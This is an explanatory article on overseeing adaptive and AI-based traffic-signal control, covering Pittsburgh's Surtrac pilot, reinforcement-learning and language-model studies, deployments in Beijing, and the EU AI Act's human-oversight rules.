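The monitor also cannot detect a plan that is legal but harmful. Suppose a railway crosses a road 75 metres before a traffic light, with room for ten cars in between. Ten cars arrive in each one-minute cycle, and one can leave every two seconds, so a 20-second green clears them all. If the software cuts that green to 14 seconds to help a busier street, only seven cars leave and three remain. Within two or three cycles, a car is standing on the tracks, but the monitor does not act because no conflicting greens have appeared.

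### Pittsburgh's adaptive signals

Pittsburgh has used Surtrac, an adaptive signal system developed at Carnegie Mellon University, since 2012. *SURTRAC* (Smith, Barlow and colleagues, 2013) describes a pilot at nine junctions in the East Liberty neighbourhood. Surtrac calculates a new schedule from current traffic instead of learning from past trials, but the paper is useful here because it details which decisions the software took over and which stayed with the controller.

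A computer in each cabinet repeats these steps, as often as once a second:

1. Cameras count vehicles near the junction, and neighbouring junctions send forecasts of the traffic they are about to release.
2. The program groups the vehicles into clusters, such as a waiting queue or a moving platoon, and treats each cluster as a job waiting for the same machine.
3. It searches for the order of jobs that causes the least total delay, using traffic forecasts for the next two minutes. When two partial schedules have served the same clusters and ended on the same phase, it keeps only the one with less delay. This makes the search fast enough to repeat continually.
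4. It sends the start of the schedule to the signal controller, and its own traffic forecast to the next junctions.

The controller still enforces minimum and maximum green times and the change from one phase to the next. Surtrac can only send it requests for green, like those a road detector would normally send. In the pilot, the software could extend or end a phase but not reorder the phases. However, the developers raised the maximum green times when they installed the software, which loosened one of the limits on it.

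If a junction loses contact with a neighbouring junction for less than about 20 seconds, it uses recent data. After that, it estimates arrivals from the traffic at its own stop line. In a longer failure, it can fall back on default green times. The old settings stay in the controller, so staff can restore them easily.

Carnegie Mellon University operates Surtrac on Pittsburgh's traffic signals under an agreement with the city, according to Iteris' *CMU Surtrac Signal System*. The university's *Surtrac 2.0*, which describes a later upgrade, states that city staff can monitor junctions online, receive alerts and change the minimum and maximum phase times. Nobody approves each green light, so the staff's authority lies mainly in setting limits.

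Smith and colleagues measured the effect by repeatedly driving 12 routes through the area, in March 2012 with the old signal timings and in June with Surtrac.

| Period | Reduction in travel time | Reduction in waiting time | Reduction in stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning rush | 30% | 48% | 29% |
| Midday | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Evening rush | 23% | 36% | 9% |
| Later evening | 18% | 28% | 35% |
| Overall | 26% | 41% | 31% |

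These are large improvements, but the developers tested their own system with only 13 sets of drives before and 13 after. One of the nine junctions had previously run a single plan with no coordination, so a conventional update might have achieved part of the gain. Some drivers also lost time, as performance got worse on four of the 12 routes in every period except midday. Traffic was about 5 per cent heavier in June, which if anything counts in Surtrac's favour.

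The test drives could not measure the effects on pedestrians. Mobility Lab, a transport research organisation, reports that early in the deployment, pedestrians complained of very long waits at signals optimised for cars. The signal timing was a real example of a harmful plan that a conflict monitor would accept. The later upgrade linked the traffic lights more closely to the walk signals to give pedestrians much more time to cross.

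By 2022, Pittsburgh was planning to extend the technology to nearly 150 junctions, according to Route Fifty's *Signals Along 'Smart Spines' Optimize Traffic Flow* (2022).

### How ambulances and staff override the timings

Emergency vehicles override ordinary signal timings through preemption, which switches the lights from normal control to a special mode. The controller ends the conflicting greens and runs the yellow and clearance intervals before giving the ambulance or fire engine a green, so even an immediate override takes several seconds.

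Buses usually get a weaker form called signal priority, which can hold a green light a little longer or shorten a red one. San Jose, California, says an AI system of this kind made its bus routes 20 per cent faster, according to Fast Company's *San Jose just made its buses 20% faster*.

Smith and colleagues do not explain how emergency vehicles override Surtrac. Because Surtrac only sends requests to the controller, the controller's emergency preemption should take precedence. In 2022, Pittsburgh was also preparing to buy a central priority system, Thompson-Graves told a regional transport forum (*City of Pittsburgh*, 2022).

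People at the roadside can also intervene. NEMA's standard defines one switch that stops normal operation so someone can change the lights by hand, for example with a pushbutton, and another that makes the junction's lights flash. The conflict monitor measures the lamps' voltages regardless of who or what chose the lights, so it can also catch a conflict under manual control.

### Software that only recommends

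Other systems leave the decision to an engineer. Google's Green Light project estimates delays from drivers' location data and suggests new timings, which a city's engineers can accept or ignore. *Chat2SPaT* presents a language-model tool that turns an engineer's description of a signal plan into detailed settings. In June 2026, Washington, DC announced that it was extending a monitoring platform to more than 1,600 signals. The city's transport department describes the platform as a way to monitor performance, not to control the lights (DDOT, 2026).

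An engineer reviewing a recommendation has time to check a map for a railway crossing or a school, and to ask why the software recommends shortening a green light. But the timings cannot adapt to a crash or a sudden crowd until someone approves a change. If the recommendations are usually good, engineers can also start approving them out of habit, much as Uber's test driver stopped watching the road when little went wrong.

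### Results from streets and simulators

Reinforcement learning has controlled at least one real junction, in the German town of Lemgo. The research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-INA and partners including the state road authority finished a 30-month project there in August 2022, according to the institute's *Zukunft der Ampel wird weiter erforscht*. In *Project KISLEK*, which describes a follow-up project on several connected junctions, the institute claims a world first and a reduction in travel times of around 10 per cent.

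Simulations usually show larger gains. In *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026), a learned controller at one simulated junction cut average delay by 46 per cent compared with fixed timings and 34 per cent compared with actuated control. *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), also conducted entirely in simulation, tested a more realistic eight-phase controller against a stronger baseline, an actuated system with optimised settings. Delay fell by 11 to 32 per cent, depending on the direction of travel.

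Some of the difference comes from the choice of comparison, since almost any adaptive system should beat a fixed plan when traffic varies. Realism also matters, and *Adaptive Traffic Signal Control based on Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that almost all earlier studies simplified the signals, for example by fixing the order of phases. *Systematic Analyses of Reinforcement Learning Controllers in Signalized Urban Corridors* (2026) lists traffic unlike anything in the training data among the main obstacles to practical use.

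Language models are further from proven use. *DGLight* (2026) trains an eight-billion-parameter Llama model to control several junctions and explain its choices in words. *Virtual Traffic Police* (2026) warns that a language model in direct control may respond too slowly or make unreliable decisions, and favours having it supervise a conventional controller. A review, *Large Multimodal Agents for Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2026), finds no evidence that language-model agents control signals better than specialised methods. The signal-control studies it covers tested the models in simulation or on stored data. The review finds a better case for using language models to explain incidents, suggest strategies and adjust settings within limits.

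Beijing has put signal-control software into use ahead of this research. In Chaoyang district, one software agent looks for more than 30 kinds of traffic event, another writes new timings and a third puts them into effect. Beijing Daily reports that average delays fell by at least 15 per cent at the main junctions. *北京19个路口上线AI红绿灯，拥堵指数下降约19%* (Beijing Daily, 2026) reports that a "large model" in Haidian district can produce about 200 timing plans in 50 seconds and lengthen a green by 1 to 15 seconds. Speeds rose by about 21 per cent at 13 of the 19 junctions. Neither report describes a controlled comparison or specifies whether a language model chooses the timings, so they do not contradict the review.

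Officials' totals can also make a small effect sound large. In Tees Valley, England, where software adjusts 196 sets of signals, the authorities say drivers saved about 5,000 hours in a year at six busy locations, according to tportal's *Ovo uskoro čeka Zagreb*, which cites the BBC. That averages 2.3 hours a day at each location. Assuming 20,000 vehicles pass each location daily, the average saving is 0.4 seconds per vehicle.

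### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, which Annex III says include AI used as a safety component in managing and operating road traffic. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026) explains that a safety component is one whose failure could endanger people or property. ERTICO, a European partnership of transport companies and public bodies, gives traffic control centres as an example of a high-risk setting, but the Act does not cover every program in such a centre.

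Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the makers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse its decisions, and stop it safely. They must also watch for the tendency to trust the system too much, which the Act calls automation bias. The Act does not require a human to approve every decision, and oversight should match the system's risk and autonomy.

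The EU AI Act leaves cars and other vehicles that need EU type approval mainly to vehicle law, although the European Commission must take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new vehicle rules. Article 14, on human oversight, therefore applies directly to some traffic-signal software but not to a robotaxi's driving system.

The high-risk duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amending law that entered into force in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including road traffic, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, as National Law Review reported.

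Vendors may dispute that signal-timing software counts as a safety component. Timings alone can put a car on the tracks, as in the railway example. This weakens any argument that a failure of the software causes only delay because the controller and the conflict monitor prevent dangerous lights.

### Oversight when nobody can keep up

A right to override a system is of little use to people who cannot judge its choices in time. In a city with 150 adaptive junctions, each with four phases and a 90-second cycle, the signals change phase 24,000 times an hour, or nearly seven times a second. No control room could assess those changes individually. In Haidian, the model produced 200 plans in 50 seconds. A person spending ten seconds on each would need 33 minutes to review them all, though checking only the plans the system actually used would be enough.

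A language model's written explanations help less than they seem to, because they take time to read and a plausible reason does not prove that the choice was good or that the reason given led to it. Explanations are more useful after an incident, when an engineer can compare them with the traffic records. Sharma and Pursiainen also point out that a continuous stream of alerts can overload operators, and that stress worsens people's judgement in a crisis.

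Under the proposed approach, "bounded autonomy", software may act without approval on routine or very fast tasks, within limits that people set in advance and it cannot override. People set the goals, approve decisions with serious consequences before they take effect, and take charge when something unexpected happens. Surtrac's minimum and maximum green times are limits of this kind. Article 14 is compatible with this approach because it allows oversight through constraints built into a system as well as through a person watching it.

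Setting limits is a better use of human judgement than watching seven changes a second, but only if the limits are the right ones. Even when each change is capped, repeated changes can add up to a large effect. In the railway example, taking six seconds from one green looked minor, but repeating it every cycle filled the road. The repeated nose-down commands on the Boeing 737 MAX added up in the same way.

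The city should therefore also limit the results. A detector near the railway could force a green light when the queue gets too close to the tracks, and a timer could guarantee pedestrians a crossing after a maximum wait. Both are simple safety checkers that work without an operator's approval.

Such limits protect only against harms that somebody has anticipated. In Pittsburgh, the original test did not measure how long pedestrians waited, and the developers dealt with those waits only after pedestrians complained. Over days or weeks, staff can look for problems like this in complaints, crash reports and records of how long each group waits, and then change the limits.
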